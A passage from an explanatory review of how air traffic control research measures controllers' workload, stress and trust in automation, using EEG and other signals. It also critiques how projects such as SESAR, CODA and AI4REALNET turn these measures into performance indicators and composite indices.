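| Heart activity | Heart rate and how it varies | Stress, workload | About 30 seconds for variability | Physical effort |
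| Eye tracking | Gaze direction, pupil size | Attention, vigilance | Under a second for gaze | Lighting, looking without noticing |

No signal is specific to one state. Hopko and Mehta (2021), in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, point out that a faster heartbeat may come from physical work or from anxiety. The body's stress response can also be slow. Borghini and colleagues cite an experiment in which cortisol, a stress hormone, peaked more than 15 minutes after a stress test ended.

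Researchers have tried to use EEG to tell mental fatigue, effort and workload apart. Dasari, Shou and Ding (2017), in *ICA-Derived EEG Correlates to Mental Fatigue, Effort, and Workload*, recorded people during a two-hour simulated control task, split the mixed scalp signal into components, and related these to the three states. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* recorded the EEG of 14 professional Italian controllers at two levels of automation to study vigilance.

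### From brain waves to a workload score

EEG software separates the voltage changes at the scalp into frequency bands. When a task gets harder, theta waves (roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second) usually get stronger over the front of the head, and alpha waves (roughly 8 to 12) get weaker over the parietal area, towards the back. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, used this pattern to calculate a running score of mental workload.

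1. Nine electrodes in a cap record the EEG 256 times a second.
2. Software removes the effect of eye blinks, cuts the recording into overlapping two-second windows and discards any window with implausibly large or sudden changes.
3. For each remaining window, it measures frontal theta and parietal alpha, with band limits adjusted to the person's own alpha frequency.
4. The controller handles three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. A classifier picks the measurements that best separate the two and gives each one a weight.
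5. During later work, the software applies these weights to every new window and averages the results over the last 30 seconds.
6. If the average is above a threshold, the software classes the workload as high.

The score for one window is

score = sum of (weight × band strength) + constant

A simplified score might be 0.5 + 0.3 × theta − 0.2 × alpha, with both bands measured as deviations from the controller's own average. If theta is +1 and alpha is −1 in hard traffic, the score is 1. If the signs reverse in easy traffic, the score is 0. The study's thresholds averaged 0.48, so if the score jumped from 0 to 1, the 30-second average would take about 15 seconds to cross that level. A ten-second burst of work would be too short to push the average over it. The team and the controllers chose 30 seconds together because a shorter average would have made the support switch on and off too often.

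On the calibration traffic, the classifier labelled about 75% of windows correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging over 30 seconds should improve accuracy, and Aricò and colleagues cite earlier work that reached 95% with about 30 seconds of signal. But neighbouring windows share 94% of their data, so the 75% figure is too high if overlapping windows ended up in both the training and the test data.

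Overload is also much rarer on a normal shift than in the traffic used to calibrate the software, which is hard half the time. Suppose a controller is overloaded for 40 minutes out of 1,000, and the software correctly classifies 75% of the overloaded minutes and 75% of the rest. It would detect 30 overloaded minutes and raise 240 false alarms, so one alarm in nine would be correct. At 95% accuracy, it would detect 38 and raise 48 false alarms, so fewer than half the alarms would be correct.

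### Letting the index switch support on

Aricò and colleagues used the score for adaptive automation, which adjusts how much help people get to how much they need. False alarms matter less here if the help is harmless. Their system hid non-critical alerts and irrelevant aircraft, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio and made conflict alerts easier to notice.

Twelve students near the end of their training at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse, each worked through two 15-minute scenarios. The traffic was easy for the first five minutes and hard for the last five. In one scenario the index could switch the support on, and in the other the researchers only recorded it. They randomised the order of the scenarios.

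The index switched the support on more often in hard traffic than in easy (p = 0.04). In hard traffic, the workload score was lower when support was available (p = 0.04), and the students carried out actions on the interface faster (p = 0.045). Their NASA-TLX ratings were not significantly lower with support (p = 0.068), although the paper's discussion presents them as confirmation. Each rating covered the whole scenario, including the easy part, so it could have missed a real difference in the hard part.

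The trial shows that the index can control a display in real time, but not that brain signals are the best trigger. No students had the support on all the time or switched on by the number of aircraft, and either approach might have worked just as well. The lower workload score is also hard to interpret because the support removed aircraft from the screen, and alpha waves tend to strengthen when people have less to look at. The faster actions are better evidence because they were not measured by EEG.

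NINA, a European research project, developed a proof of concept for the same idea. It was meant to respond to complex traffic, time pressure and fatigue by choosing a suitable form of support, then withdraw that support once the controller had recovered. The support ranged from leaving the controller fully in charge to deciding on and carrying out some actions, according to *How can neuroscience support the development of ATM in the future?*, an International Airport Review article by staff of Deep Blue, the Italian company that coordinated NINA. If the system can decide and act, a false alarm could take a decision away from a controller who is coping well. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to the opposite problem, controllers who fall out of the loop when automation handles most tasks.

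### Talking, moving and coming back the next day

Controllers talk for much of their working day, and the jaw and scalp muscles produce electrical signals far stronger than the brain's. Software can discard the time windows most contaminated by muscle signals, but this leaves gaps. Borghini and colleagues lost about 20% of their windows this way. Controllers talk and move more when traffic is heavy, so the most data may be missing when overload is most likely.

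Muscle activity that escapes the filter is a more serious problem because it can be mistaken for a brain response to workload. It overlaps most with the fast beta and gamma waves. Shao, Li and Sun (2024), in *Air Traffic Controller Workload Detection Based on EEG Signals*, found that gamma-based indicators detected controllers' workload more accurately than traditional ones. If the controllers also talked more or tensed their jaws in the harder scenarios, some of that accuracy could come from muscles. The muscle signal might still help detect workload, but not when controllers use datalink instead of speaking.

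Calibration is another practical difficulty. In the 2016 trial, each student had their own weights and threshold, set shortly before the test. These settings may work less well the next day if the cap sits slightly differently or the controller has slept badly. A classifier with too many measurements can also fit accidental features of the calibration session, so Aricò and colleagues added a rule that stops adding measurements once they bring little improvement. Six minutes of calibration per shift might be acceptable in a research project, but a control centre would have to find time for it with every controller.

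A model that works for everyone would avoid this, but it is harder to build. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) tried to predict trust from gaze and body signals, and tested its models only on people whose data had not been used to train them. It notes that heart and skin signals are known to generalise poorly between people.

Much of the work with controllers comes from one network around the Sapienza University of Rome and its spin-off company BrainSigns, and some of the network's members patented the classification method. Independent tests therefore matter more. In Germany, Radüntz, Fürstenau and colleagues (2020), in *Indexing Mental Workload During Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks*, moved a different EEG method from the laboratory to simulated air traffic control to validate it under realistic conditions.

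### Six ways to stress a controller

Deep Blue also coordinated STRESS, whose partners included Sapienza University, ENAC, EUROCONTROL and Anadolu University in Turkey. The project aimed to measure stress, attention and vigilance as well as workload in highly automated air traffic control.

Borghini and colleagues, from many of the same organisations, ran an hour-long simulation of the airspace around Istanbul with 16 men who had just finished their training. To keep workload from passing for stress, they gave each quarter of an hour the same sequence of light, medium and heavy traffic. Controllers and instructors had helped to choose six stressful events, each lasting 20 seconds. The second quarter had three that were meant to be moderately stressful:

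- a conflict in a crowded part of the airspace, with little time to solve it
- a failure that showed an aircraft at the wrong altitude and set off a conflict alert
- a technician standing beside the controller with a loudly ringing phone

In the third quarter, noise drowned out a pilot's radio, an aircraft made an emergency descent through other traffic, and the radar picture disappeared. The first and last quarters had no such events.

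The equal traffic helps separate stress from workload, but not completely, because a controller without a radar picture has more to remember and work out. Only the ringing phone added pressure without adding control work.

Every five minutes, the controllers rated their own stress over the radio, and experts sitting behind them rated the controllers' stress and efficiency. EEG activity in all bands and skin conductance level were higher in the third quarter than in the first. Heart-rate variability also changed, but average heart rate did not change significantly. Neither the skin nor the heart measure distinguished the four quarters by itself, so the researchers combined them with the EEG in a single stress index.

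| Quarter | Stressful events | Controllers' stress ratings | Experts' efficiency ratings | Combined index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | Low | High | Lowest |
| 2 | Three moderate | High | Lower | Higher |
| 3 | Three severe | High | Lower | Highest |
| 4 | None | Low | Lower | As high as in the third quarter |

The index distinguished between two stress levels at a time with just over 80% accuracy. It also correlated with efficiency (−0.33), whereas an index based on EEG alone did not. Borghini and colleagues conclude that stress continued in the last quarter without the controllers or the experts noticing.

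A simpler explanation is that the index measured time. All 16 controllers went through the quarters in the same order, and the researchers trained the classifier to separate parts of the first quarter from parts of the third. Anything that changes steadily over an hour would help the classifier separate them, including fatigue, boredom, drying gel and sweat under the electrodes. An index that measured time would rise from quarter to quarter and stay high at the end, much as this one did. Fatigue could also explain why efficiency did not recover.

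The researchers did not randomise the order of the phases because stress lasts for an unpredictable time and could have carried over into the next phase. That is a real difficulty, but a second group could have worked the same hour of traffic without the events. If the index had risen just as much in that group, it would not be measuring stress.

The disagreement in the last quarter also illustrates a general problem. Researchers often validate a signal by showing that it agrees with people's ratings, then present it as better than ratings when the two disagree. For example, *How Neurophysiological Measures Can be Used to Enhance the Evaluation* reports that, in a remote tower trial, an EEG index showed higher workload for runway incursions than for another kind of alert, while ratings showed no difference. The index may well be right, since an aircraft or vehicle in the wrong place on a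 runway requires urgent action. But to establish this, researchers need a third measure independent of both, such as controllers' response times.

### Mapping one controller's performance envelope

The human performance envelope is the range of conditions in which a person can still perform acceptably. The idea dates from 1985 and considers mental states together, because a controller with a high workload may cope if they are alert and calm but not if they are also stressed. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026), a study partly funded through STRESS, tried to measure these states together in 20 professional controllers, but technical problems left usable data from 17.

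The controllers managed dense traffic for 24 minutes, with more than 15 aircraft on average and up to three conflicts at once. For the first eight minutes they had advanced tools, including one that solved conflicts with small speed changes. They worked without these tools for the next eight minutes, then with faulty versions for the last eight. For instance, the conflict solver marked some aircraft as handled but did nothing about them.

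The researchers calculated all five mental states from the EEG:

| State | How they calculated it |
| --- | --- |
| Workload | Frontal theta divided by parietal upper alpha |
| Effort | Frontal theta |
| Attention | Frontal alpha, with the sign reversed |
| Vigilance | Frontal beta, with the sign reversed |
| Stress | Parietal upper beta |

They then tested whether the recent past of one state helped to predict another, after taking the other three into account. The strength of a link is

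link = ½ × ln(error variance without the state / error variance with it)

The link from stress to attention is 0.09 if leaving out stress raises the error variance for attention from 1.0 to 1.2, and 0 if leaving it out makes no difference. According to the study, such a link means that stress helps predict attention, not that it causes changes in attention.

For each of the five states, the researchers multiplied its importance in the network by the share of the 20 possible links between states that were present, then divided the result by a measure of how disordered the links were. They plotted the five results as the corners of a pentagon, whose area is the envelope. A large area means that the states are closely linked, but it does not directly show whether workload or stress is high.

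The envelope did not differ significantly between the three phases (p = 0.33), and neither did the performance measure or the ratings. The researchers suggest that controllers always try to do their best, which may be true. But unless the controllers coped equally well in all three phases, a measure that doesn't change when tools disappear or start to fail would be of little use as a warning.

The positive results come from comparing moments within the session. The average area was 0.11 when each controller performed best and 0.07 when they performed worst (p = 0.009). Because area grows with the square of a shape's width, this difference corresponds to corner values about a fifth lower. Envelope and performance correlated at 0.5 over time (p = 0.04).

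How much this means depends on the performance measure, which was

performance = (expert's rating / controller's own rating) / reaction time

Every minute, a pop-up asked controllers how satisfied they were with their handling of the traffic. Reaction time is how long they took to answer. If the expert gives a 4 and the controller answers with a 4 after two seconds, the performance score is 0.5. If a more modest controller answers with a 2 for the same work, also after two seconds, the score doubles to 1.0. The expert gave only one rating per phase, so minute-to-minute changes within a phase came from the controller's answers and reaction times. The study therefore validates a brain signal partly against self-ratings and partly against a secondary task that measures spare capacity.

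The signals add to the uncertainty because the workload and effort measures both include frontal theta, so an error in that band affects both. The researchers also used estimates to replace the roughly 20% of data lost to artefacts, which may have made the signals smoother and easier to predict. They describe the study as a proof of concept and call for confirmation in larger groups, with the analysis fixed in advance. Such a test would measure performance better by counting the conflicts that controllers missed or solved late.

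### Reading trust from the brain or the eyes

According to International Airport Review, workload in the STRESS experiments fell most for the controllers who trusted the automation, while sceptical controllers used mental effort to check it. The article gives no figures. If the finding holds, an EEG workload score partly reflects trust, though a low score is as ambiguous as a low workload rating.

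In *A Quantum-Inspired Model for Human-Automation Trust in Air Traffic Control*, Pushparaj, Ayeni and colleagues looked for trust in the brain more directly. They scanned people's brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen, while the participants watched five videos of possible conflicts and accepted or rejected an automated warning about each. The analysis covered two former controllers and two students. The researchers interpreted activity in some regions as trust and in others as distrust. Because they saw both at once, they concluded that the two can coexist.

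This conclusion goes well beyond the data. Pushparaj and colleagues interpreted the brain regions using studies of trust between people, but regions linked to risk or reward are active in many situations unrelated to trust. All the warnings were accurate, so the study could not show whether the activity changed when the tool was wrong. The results also relate activity to the videos and prompts, not to whether the participants accepted the advice. Pushparaj and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the borrowed interpretations.

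Hopko and Mehta reviewed eleven brain studies of trust in automation, including this one, and found that the brain locations linked to trust differed widely. They doubt that a signal found with one technology will work with another, and point out that many studies validate signals against questionnaires. A brain measure validated this way has the same problems as the questionnaire.

Such a signal can easily mislead, as a study of music recommendations shows. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (Cheung, Shih and colleagues, 2025), 30 people used three systems that predicted whether they would like a song. The systems were right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time.

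| System's accuracy | Trust rating | Frontal theta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | Highest | Lowest |
| 50% | Middle | Highest |
| 20% | Lowest | Slightly below the 50% system, not a significant difference |

Theta distinguished the good system from the other two but did not reflect the further drop in trust for the worst one. Theta may have reflected uncertainty instead. A system that is wrong 80% of the time is still quite informative to someone who has learned to expect the opposite of what it says, while one that is right half the time gives no information. Frontal theta also rises with workload, so a rise in a controller using a new tool could mean heavier traffic, doubts about the tool or both.

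High accuracy does not always show what a classifier has detected. In a study of people working with robots, *PPTP* (2025) sorted 30 people's trust into three levels with 78.5% accuracy from body signals, and 81.1% when a performance measure was added. If a robot behaves differently at each trust level, a classifier could reach such figures by detecting people's reactions to the robot's behaviour, such as surprise or physical effort, rather than their trust.

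Surprise may be the most useful signal to look for. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review, calls brain measures of trust "relatively new and somewhat exploratory" but notes that EEG can show when people's expectations fail as they monitor imperfect automation. A controller who is surprised by a tool's error presumably expected it to be right. A lack of surprise is harder to interpret, because the controller may have expected the error or missed it.

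Eye tracking is easier to interpret because it records something a controller does. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people who had more trust in the automation's performance looked at it less often. Trust based on how the automation worked or why its designers built it showed no such link.

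A controller who looks at a conflict list less often may trust the tool more, or may need to give the radar display all their attention. Neither gaze nor brain activity can show whether trust is justified, which depends on how often the tool is right.

### When the employer can see the reading

Controllers can decide what to write on a form but have little control over what electrodes pick up. This helps researchers because, as Hopko and Mehta note, workers may answer safety questions the way their employer expects. But controllers lose the choice of what to disclose, and the information could affect their careers. Borghini and colleagues point out that European rules require air traffic control providers to manage controllers' stress, and that the medical assessment for a licence considers stress-related symptoms.

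Projects that plan to use such signals at work may not have settled this question. SESAR 3 JU's *D2.2* (2024) describes CODA, a digital assistant meant to predict controllers' mental states and step in before problems arise. The document assumes that real-time assessment of those states "is allowed". Another European project, TRUSTY, also uses EEG and skin conductance to measure stress and cognitive load, according to Mälardalen University's *D5.1 Report on the methodology of Human factors countermeasures* (2025).

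A false alarm that highlights an aircraft for half a minute does little harm, but the same false alarm in a personnel file could count against a controller who was coping well. A provider could protect controllers by using the readings only to switch support on and deleting them after each shift, but that would also destroy the records needed to find out how often the system was wrong.

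## How do projects turn trust and workload into performance indicators?

If eight controllers each work five one-hour runs and rate their workload every two minutes, they produce 1,200 ratings, plus the trust forms and EEG data. The people who decide whether a tool moves to the next stage of development usually see only a few numbers. Workload is fairly easy to reduce to such a number, but trust is harder because a project team can rarely say in advance what score to aim for.

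### From a rating to a KPI

A key performance indicator (KPI) needs a detailed definition. For example, *GANP Potential Performance Indicators*, published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, includes the share of flights that depart on time. The entry lists the data needed (the scheduled departure time and the actual time the aircraft leaves its stand), excludes unscheduled flights, and divides on-time departures by scheduled departures. ICAO recommends counting a flight as on time if it leaves within either 5 or 15 minutes of schedule. If 150 of an airport's 200 scheduled flights meet the 5-minute limit and 180 meet the 15-minute limit, its punctuality is 75% or 90%, depending on the limit used.

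The time limit determines what counts as on time. To judge whether the percentage on time is good enough, an airport also needs a target and usually a baseline for comparison. A project might fill in the same details for workload and trust as follows.

| | Punctuality | Workload | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Share of scheduled flights leaving within 15 minutes of schedule | Share of ISA ratings at 4 or above | Average SATI score for one named tool |
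| Unit | Per cent | Per cent | Points from 0 to 6 |
| Moment of measurement | Each departure | Every two minutes during a run | After the last run |
| Baseline | The previous year | Same controllers and traffic without the tool | Same controllers rating their current tool |
| Target | At least 85% | No higher than the baseline | Unclear |

The baseline needs particular care in a simulation because controllers improve with practice. Suppose their average ISA rating is 3.2 without a new tool on Monday, 2.8 with it on Thursday, and 2.9 without it again on Friday. Practice probably explains most of the 0.4-point drop between Monday and Thursday, since the rating without the tool also fell by 0.3 points over the week.

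A project also needs a rule for excluding data, such as runs in which the simulator crashed. Excluding people is riskier than excluding runs. Hunt left out the only controller who gave up on the speed advisory, and a similar exclusion would probably raise a trust KPI by removing the person with the most doubts.

### Human performance in SESAR

SESAR, the European Union's programme for modernising air traffic management, assesses human performance because the benefits it expects depend on controllers being able to do their new jobs. According to SESAR's *Final Project Report* on this work, the assessment aims to ensure that designers take account of human strengths and weaknesses, and that a system's future users can carry out the roles and tasks it gives them.

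The SESAR programme developed a Human Performance Assessment Process for this purpose during its first phase, SESAR 1. In *Effectiveness of the application of the Human Performance Assessment Process*, Biede and Pelchen-Medwed (2017) later used their own indicators to evaluate how well it had worked. EUROCONTROL has a similar procedure, the Human Factors Case, which its *Support Material for Human Factors Case application* (2011) sets out in five stages, starting with scoping.

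Projects write up the results in a Human Performance Assessment Report, which forms Part IV of the document that specifies a new system's operation and requirements. SESAR (2019) published one on new ways of keeping aircraft separated, and SESAR (2023) published another for the 4DSkyways project. Deep Blue wrote the 2023 report, and the reviewers included Airbus and the Bulgarian and Swiss air traffic control providers.

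Controllers may be able to carry out their tasks even if a score has not improved. Suppose they handle 12 aircraft with an average ISA workload rating of 3.2, and with a new tool they handle 15 at the same rating. The tool has done what its designers wanted, even though workload has not fallen. The right target here is no increase in workload at the higher traffic level. A project that had promised lower workload would have to report a failure.

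### AI4REALNET's 62 indicators

AI4REALNET is a European project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. By September 2025 it had defined 62 key performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. The project tests AI in simulators, including BlueSky for air traffic, and uses software agents to imitate failures and cyberattacks. It measures resilience by how well the system recovers. It also has protocols for assessing operators' workload, trust and experience of using the AI.

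AI4REALNET's *Holistic framework for AI in critical network infrastructures* specifies the use cases and the quantitative and qualitative KPIs. The project's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the testing into two campaigns.

Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, name the project's main indicators of how well people and AI work together:

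- trust
- acceptability of the AI
- user experience
- quality of decisions
- balance of tasks between the AI and the operator

They say that the indicators should suit how critical the system is, but don't specify a unit, a target or when to measure for any of them. So "trust" on this list only names something to measure, and it becomes a KPI when someone fills in the rest of the table above.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues found that all three industries judge decisions by similar criteria, including trust in the AI. That is a reason to share indicators, but the same score may mean different things in each industry. GridOptions, a tool already in use in an electricity control room, offers operators several plans for preventing overloaded lines over the next 24 hours and shows the advantages and disadvantages of each. An operator who trusts it highly may still have time to compare the plans,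 but an air traffic controller with two minutes to resolve a conflict may not, so high trust in a poor tool is more dangerous in air traffic control.

Testing many KPIs also makes it likely that some results will be significant by chance. If a project tested 62 independent indicators at the usual 5% level, and the AI had no effect on any of them, it could expect about three significant results and would have a 96% chance of at least one. AI4REALNET's indicators cover three industries and some are qualitative, so no single trial is likely to test all 62. But any project with a long list should name, before the trial, the few indicators it will use to judge the outcome.

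### CODA's performance envelope

CODA, the SESAR project on a digital assistant that responds to controllers' mental states, combines its measurements in a single index. Its software predicts the traffic, the controller's upcoming tasks and the controller's mental state, then proposes flights to hand over to an AI. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, describes an index that joins three kinds of data:

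- physiological measures of workload, vigilance, fatigue and stress
- questionnaires on trust, acceptance, explainability and situation awareness
- system logs of flight paths, safety and the number of instructions

The envelope in the 2026 study of 17 controllers came from EEG alone, so the two measures differ despite their similar names. Bonelli gives no formula or weights for CODA's index, so readers can't tell how much trust contributes to it or whether more trust always raises it.

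CODA tested the system in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025 with four controllers. CODA's *Exploratory Research Plan (ERP)* (2024) set out the plan for the trials eight months earlier. The traffic followed one of three patterns: a steady rise, a gradual fall, or two sharp peaks. At the low level of autonomy, controllers had to approve each handover to the AI. At the high level, the system assigned selected flights itself, and controllers could take them back. CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) lists an EEG headset and a skin-conductance sensor among the equipment.

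| Measure | Result reported by Bonelli |
| --- | --- |
| Stress and fatigue | Lower |
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Better |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Conflicts | Fewer in peak traffic |
| Operational efficiency | Slightly better |
| Cost efficiency and amount of traffic handled | No measurable change |

Bonelli says workload did not fall because controllers were still learning the system and had to monitor the aircraft that the AI was managing. Yet CODA's July 2025 announcement of the results lists workload among the improvements, along with stress and fatigue (CODA, 2025). The announcement also covers a workshop and an earlier small simulation, so the reported improvement in workload may come from those. It may also refer to a fall too small to be statistically significant.

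The results for stress and fatigue are also tentative, since Bonelli doesn't report how large the improvements were. With only four controllers, chance is hard to rule out. If the system had no effect and each person's stress was equally likely to rise or fall, it would fall for all four one time in 16. The platform also limited how long a scenario could last, which matters especially for fatigue.

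Using the same signals to trigger help and to judge it creates another problem. Stress readings fluctuate, so if a system steps in when they are unusually high, they will tend to fall afterwards even if the help does nothing. Comparing whole runs with and without the system, in the same traffic, would avoid this problem.

Bonelli calls the index a strong indicator of how well controllers and AI work together. To check this, researchers would need a separate measure of good teamwork, such as whether controllers took back flights that the AI was handling badly. Without one, controllers who stopped monitoring the AI's aircraft could score well on the index, because the logs would look fine as long as the AI made no mistakes.

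A later CODA paper, *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (2026), is more cautious. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues restrict the assistant to non-critical tasks, leave separation and conflict resolution to the controller, and say they have not demonstrated a gain in capacity. They also argue that the quality of teamwork cannot be inferred from task performance alone, and that an evaluation should also measure the person's state and how the team interacts. This is a good reason to collect all three kinds of data, but it doesn't justify merging them into one number.

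### Ten areas and no total score

Researchers at NLR, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, helped develop an assessment framework in a SESAR project called HUCAN. The framework, described in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026), keeps the results separate for ten performance areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, societal sustainability and environmental sustainability. Trust belongs mainly to human factors, although it also appears under accountability.

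Each area receives one of three verdicts. "Acceptable" means good performance and "unacceptable" means poor performance. "Tolerable" means a middling result that a project may accept because of benefits in other areas. Only middling results can be traded off this way, so a large gain in efficiency can't make up for unacceptable safety, as it could if the results were averaged.

Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in *HUCAN*, describe the assessment as a cycle of seven steps:

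1. Agree on the objectives, the scope and the criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable performance.
2. Describe the whole system, including people's roles and the assumptions behind the design.
3. Identify what can vary, from ordinary reaction times to rare failures.
4. Construct scenarios in which these variations could seriously harm performance.
5. Assess each performance area in those scenarios.
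6. Evaluate the results together and decide whether to change the design, refine it or assess it further.
7. If the results are too uncertain for a decision, collect better data or improve the methods, then repeat step 5.

Step 7 would suit a trial like CODA's, which tested four controllers, too few to support many firm conclusions. The project could record the effect on stress as uncertain and test more people before judging it.

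Users of the framework still have to judge where "tolerable" ends, and a single verdict on human factors could hide a conflict between trust and workload, just as an average could. Stroeve and colleagues illustrate the method with an AI tool that helps controllers sequence aircraft, and they describe what they learned as qualitative.

They also exclude adaptive and generative AI, including systems like those in AI4REALNET that keep learning from their operators. Even a well-defined trust KPI can go out of date with such systems, because the tool may behave differently by the second test campaign. Controllers' trust could then be well calibrated in the first campaign and too high in the second, even if their level of trust stayed the same.

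### What European regulators ask for

Projects must also satisfy the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) before their AI can be used in a control room. In June 2026, CODA's designers were using the second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in 2024. According to Veyrié and colleagues, it defines Level 2 AI as systems in which people and AI cooperate or collaborate under human oversight. At Level 2B, the more demanding form, the person and the AI can change their strategy and reallocate tasks in real time, while they keep communicating and share a picture of the situation.

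EASA wants developers of such systems to document how tasks are divided between the person and the AI, preserve human oversight, and give users timely, understandable information. Stroeve and colleagues add that the guidance includes objectives for designing the interface and for managing errors, failures and workload. The EU's AI Act also affects aviation, through amendments to aviation law. Its requirements for high-risk systems include transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

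EASA's guidance covers trust, but a high trust score could not show that a design meets these requirements. Controllers might trust an assistant completely and still be unsure who is responsible for a flight after a handover. A project would learn more by stopping a simulation at random moments and asking controllers which flights the AI is managing.

SESAR's procedures do not yet fully match what EASA asks for. Lanzi and colleagues compared EASA's guidance with SESAR's Project Handbook and wrote preliminary guidelines to close the gaps. They warn that projects that leave certification until late in development may face an expensive redesign or fail to get approval.

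### Two tools with the same average

A composite score can hide differences between tools. Suppose a project scores two conflict detectors from 0 to 1 on trust, spare capacity and performance, with 1 as the best score. Tool A gets 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and Tool B gets 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, so both average 0.7.

Most people would choose Tool B, which leaves controllers with more spare capacity and produces better results. Tool A has a higher trust score but helps less, so its controllers may trust it too much. The scores don't prove this, because 0.9 on a trust scale and 0.6 on a performance scale are in different units, but they are a good reason to check whether controllers are missing Tool A's errors.

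A different way of combining the scores might seem to be the answer.

| Rule | Tool A | Tool B | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.70 | 0.70 | Neither |
| Trust counts for half | 0.75 | 0.65 | A |
| Trust counts for a fifth | 0.66 | 0.74 | B |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.69 | 0.68 | A, narrowly |
| Lowest of the three scores | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |

The choice of weights alone can determine which tool scores higher, and experiments cannot establish how much spare capacity should count as much as one point of trust. The last rule scores each tool by its weakest point. This is normally cautious, but here it favours Tool A because it treats the moderate trust in Tool B as a defect. All five rules treat more trust as better. If a persuasive briefing raised trust in Tool B from 0.5 to 0.8, the tool's simple average would rise to 0.8 even though the tool had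 not changed.

### Why "higher trust" is a poor target

The right level of trust depends on how reliable the tool is. Suppose a software update makes a conflict detector less reliable for climbing aircraft. Controllers notice and start checking those aircraft themselves, and their average SATI score falls from 4.5 to 3.8. They have responded correctly, but a project with a target of higher trust would record a failure, whereas it would have met its target if they had missed the fault.

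It is also easier to raise controllers' trust in a tool than to make the tool more trustworthy. A project could raise its trust score by testing only simple traffic, recruiting controllers who helped to design the tool, or ending the trial before a rare fault appears. A team under pressure to show a rising score will tend to prefer these choices, even without any dishonesty.

The risk would be greater if software automatically adjusted to meet the target. According to CORDIS, the SESAR project ASPARA plans to adapt its displays and explanations in real time to an estimate of the controller's trust. This could help a controller who doubts a good tool without reason. But if the software treated every fall in trust as a problem to correct, it would also lead controllers to dismiss justified doubts.

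A higher trust score is a sensible aim only when engineers have good evidence that controllers are rejecting a reliable tool. Bonelli lists accurate calibration of trust, rather than high trust, among the main factors in how well controllers and AI work together.

A KPI can test whether trust scores respond to the tool's quality if the project predicts the direction of change. The project might include one run with a normal conflict detector and another with a detector that misses some conflicts, and count the trial as a success if trust is clearly lower after the second. This KPI still could not show that controllers overruled the right warnings.

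### Composites as warning signs

Composite indices are more useful for drawing attention to combinations of problems that nobody would notice by looking at each one separately than for ranking. Air traffic management already has a composite index for safety. *Composite Risk Index Methodology* (2021), from EUROCONTROL's Performance Review Commission, uses weights and intermediate indices to measure total safety risk.

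Suppose a supervisor receives an alert when any of a controller's readings is more than two standard deviations above that person's normal level. During a busy period, workload, stress and fatigue are each 1.5 standard deviations above normal, so no alert appears. If the three readings normally vary independently, their sum has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73. The combined reading is then 4.5 / 1.73 = 2.6 standard deviations above normal, so an index based on the sum would trigger an alert at the same threshold.

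The benefit depends on how closely the readings are related. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the sum rises to √6, about 2.45, and the combined reading is only 1.8 standard deviations above normal. This would not trigger an alert, because three readings that usually rise together provide less evidence than three independent ones. A project would have to estimate these correlations for its own controllers.

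Controllers fill in trust questionnaires after the run, so the answers can't be used in a live index of this kind. After a trial, a composite that includes trust can help researchers decide which runs to replay. When a run has an unusual value, they can look at the separate scores and at what the controller did. A false alarm takes up some of their time, but a misleading average in a final report could get the wrong tool approved.

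## What have trials of AI tools found about trust and workload?

In trials of AI tools, controllers tend to accept advice that resembles what they would have done themselves. Explaining the advice raised trust ratings in one small trial but may have lowered agreement in another. Few of these trials published a trust score. Hardly any included wrong advice, so most can show whether controllers accepted a tool but not whether they would have overruled it when it was wrong.

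### Advice in a controller's own style

Two controllers can safely solve the same conflict in different ways, for instance by turning different aircraft. The MUFASA project tested whether controllers prefer their own way. It showed 16 controllers both disguised replays of their own earlier solutions and solutions that differed from them. The controllers accepted the replays more often and responded to them faster.

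MAHALO, a later SESAR project, tried to get the same effect with software that had learned from controllers. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report on two simulations, with 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that did the routine work and suggested a new heading when two aircraft were in conflict. Each suggestion came from one of three models:

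- a personal model, based on that controller's earlier solutions
- a group model, trained on the solutions of many controllers
- an "optimal" model, which ignored controllers' habits and looked for a safe solution with a small detour

Controllers could accept the suggestion, adjust the heading, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. They rated how much they agreed with the suggestion, how similar it was to their own solution, how well they understood it and how high their workload was. Each controller did 18 short runs, all based on two conflicts, A and B.

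| Simulation | Which advice controllers agreed with more |
| --- | --- |
| Italy, conflict A | Optimal, over both personal and group |
| Italy, conflict B | No overall difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | Personal and optimal, over group |
| Sweden, conflict B | Personal and group, over optimal |

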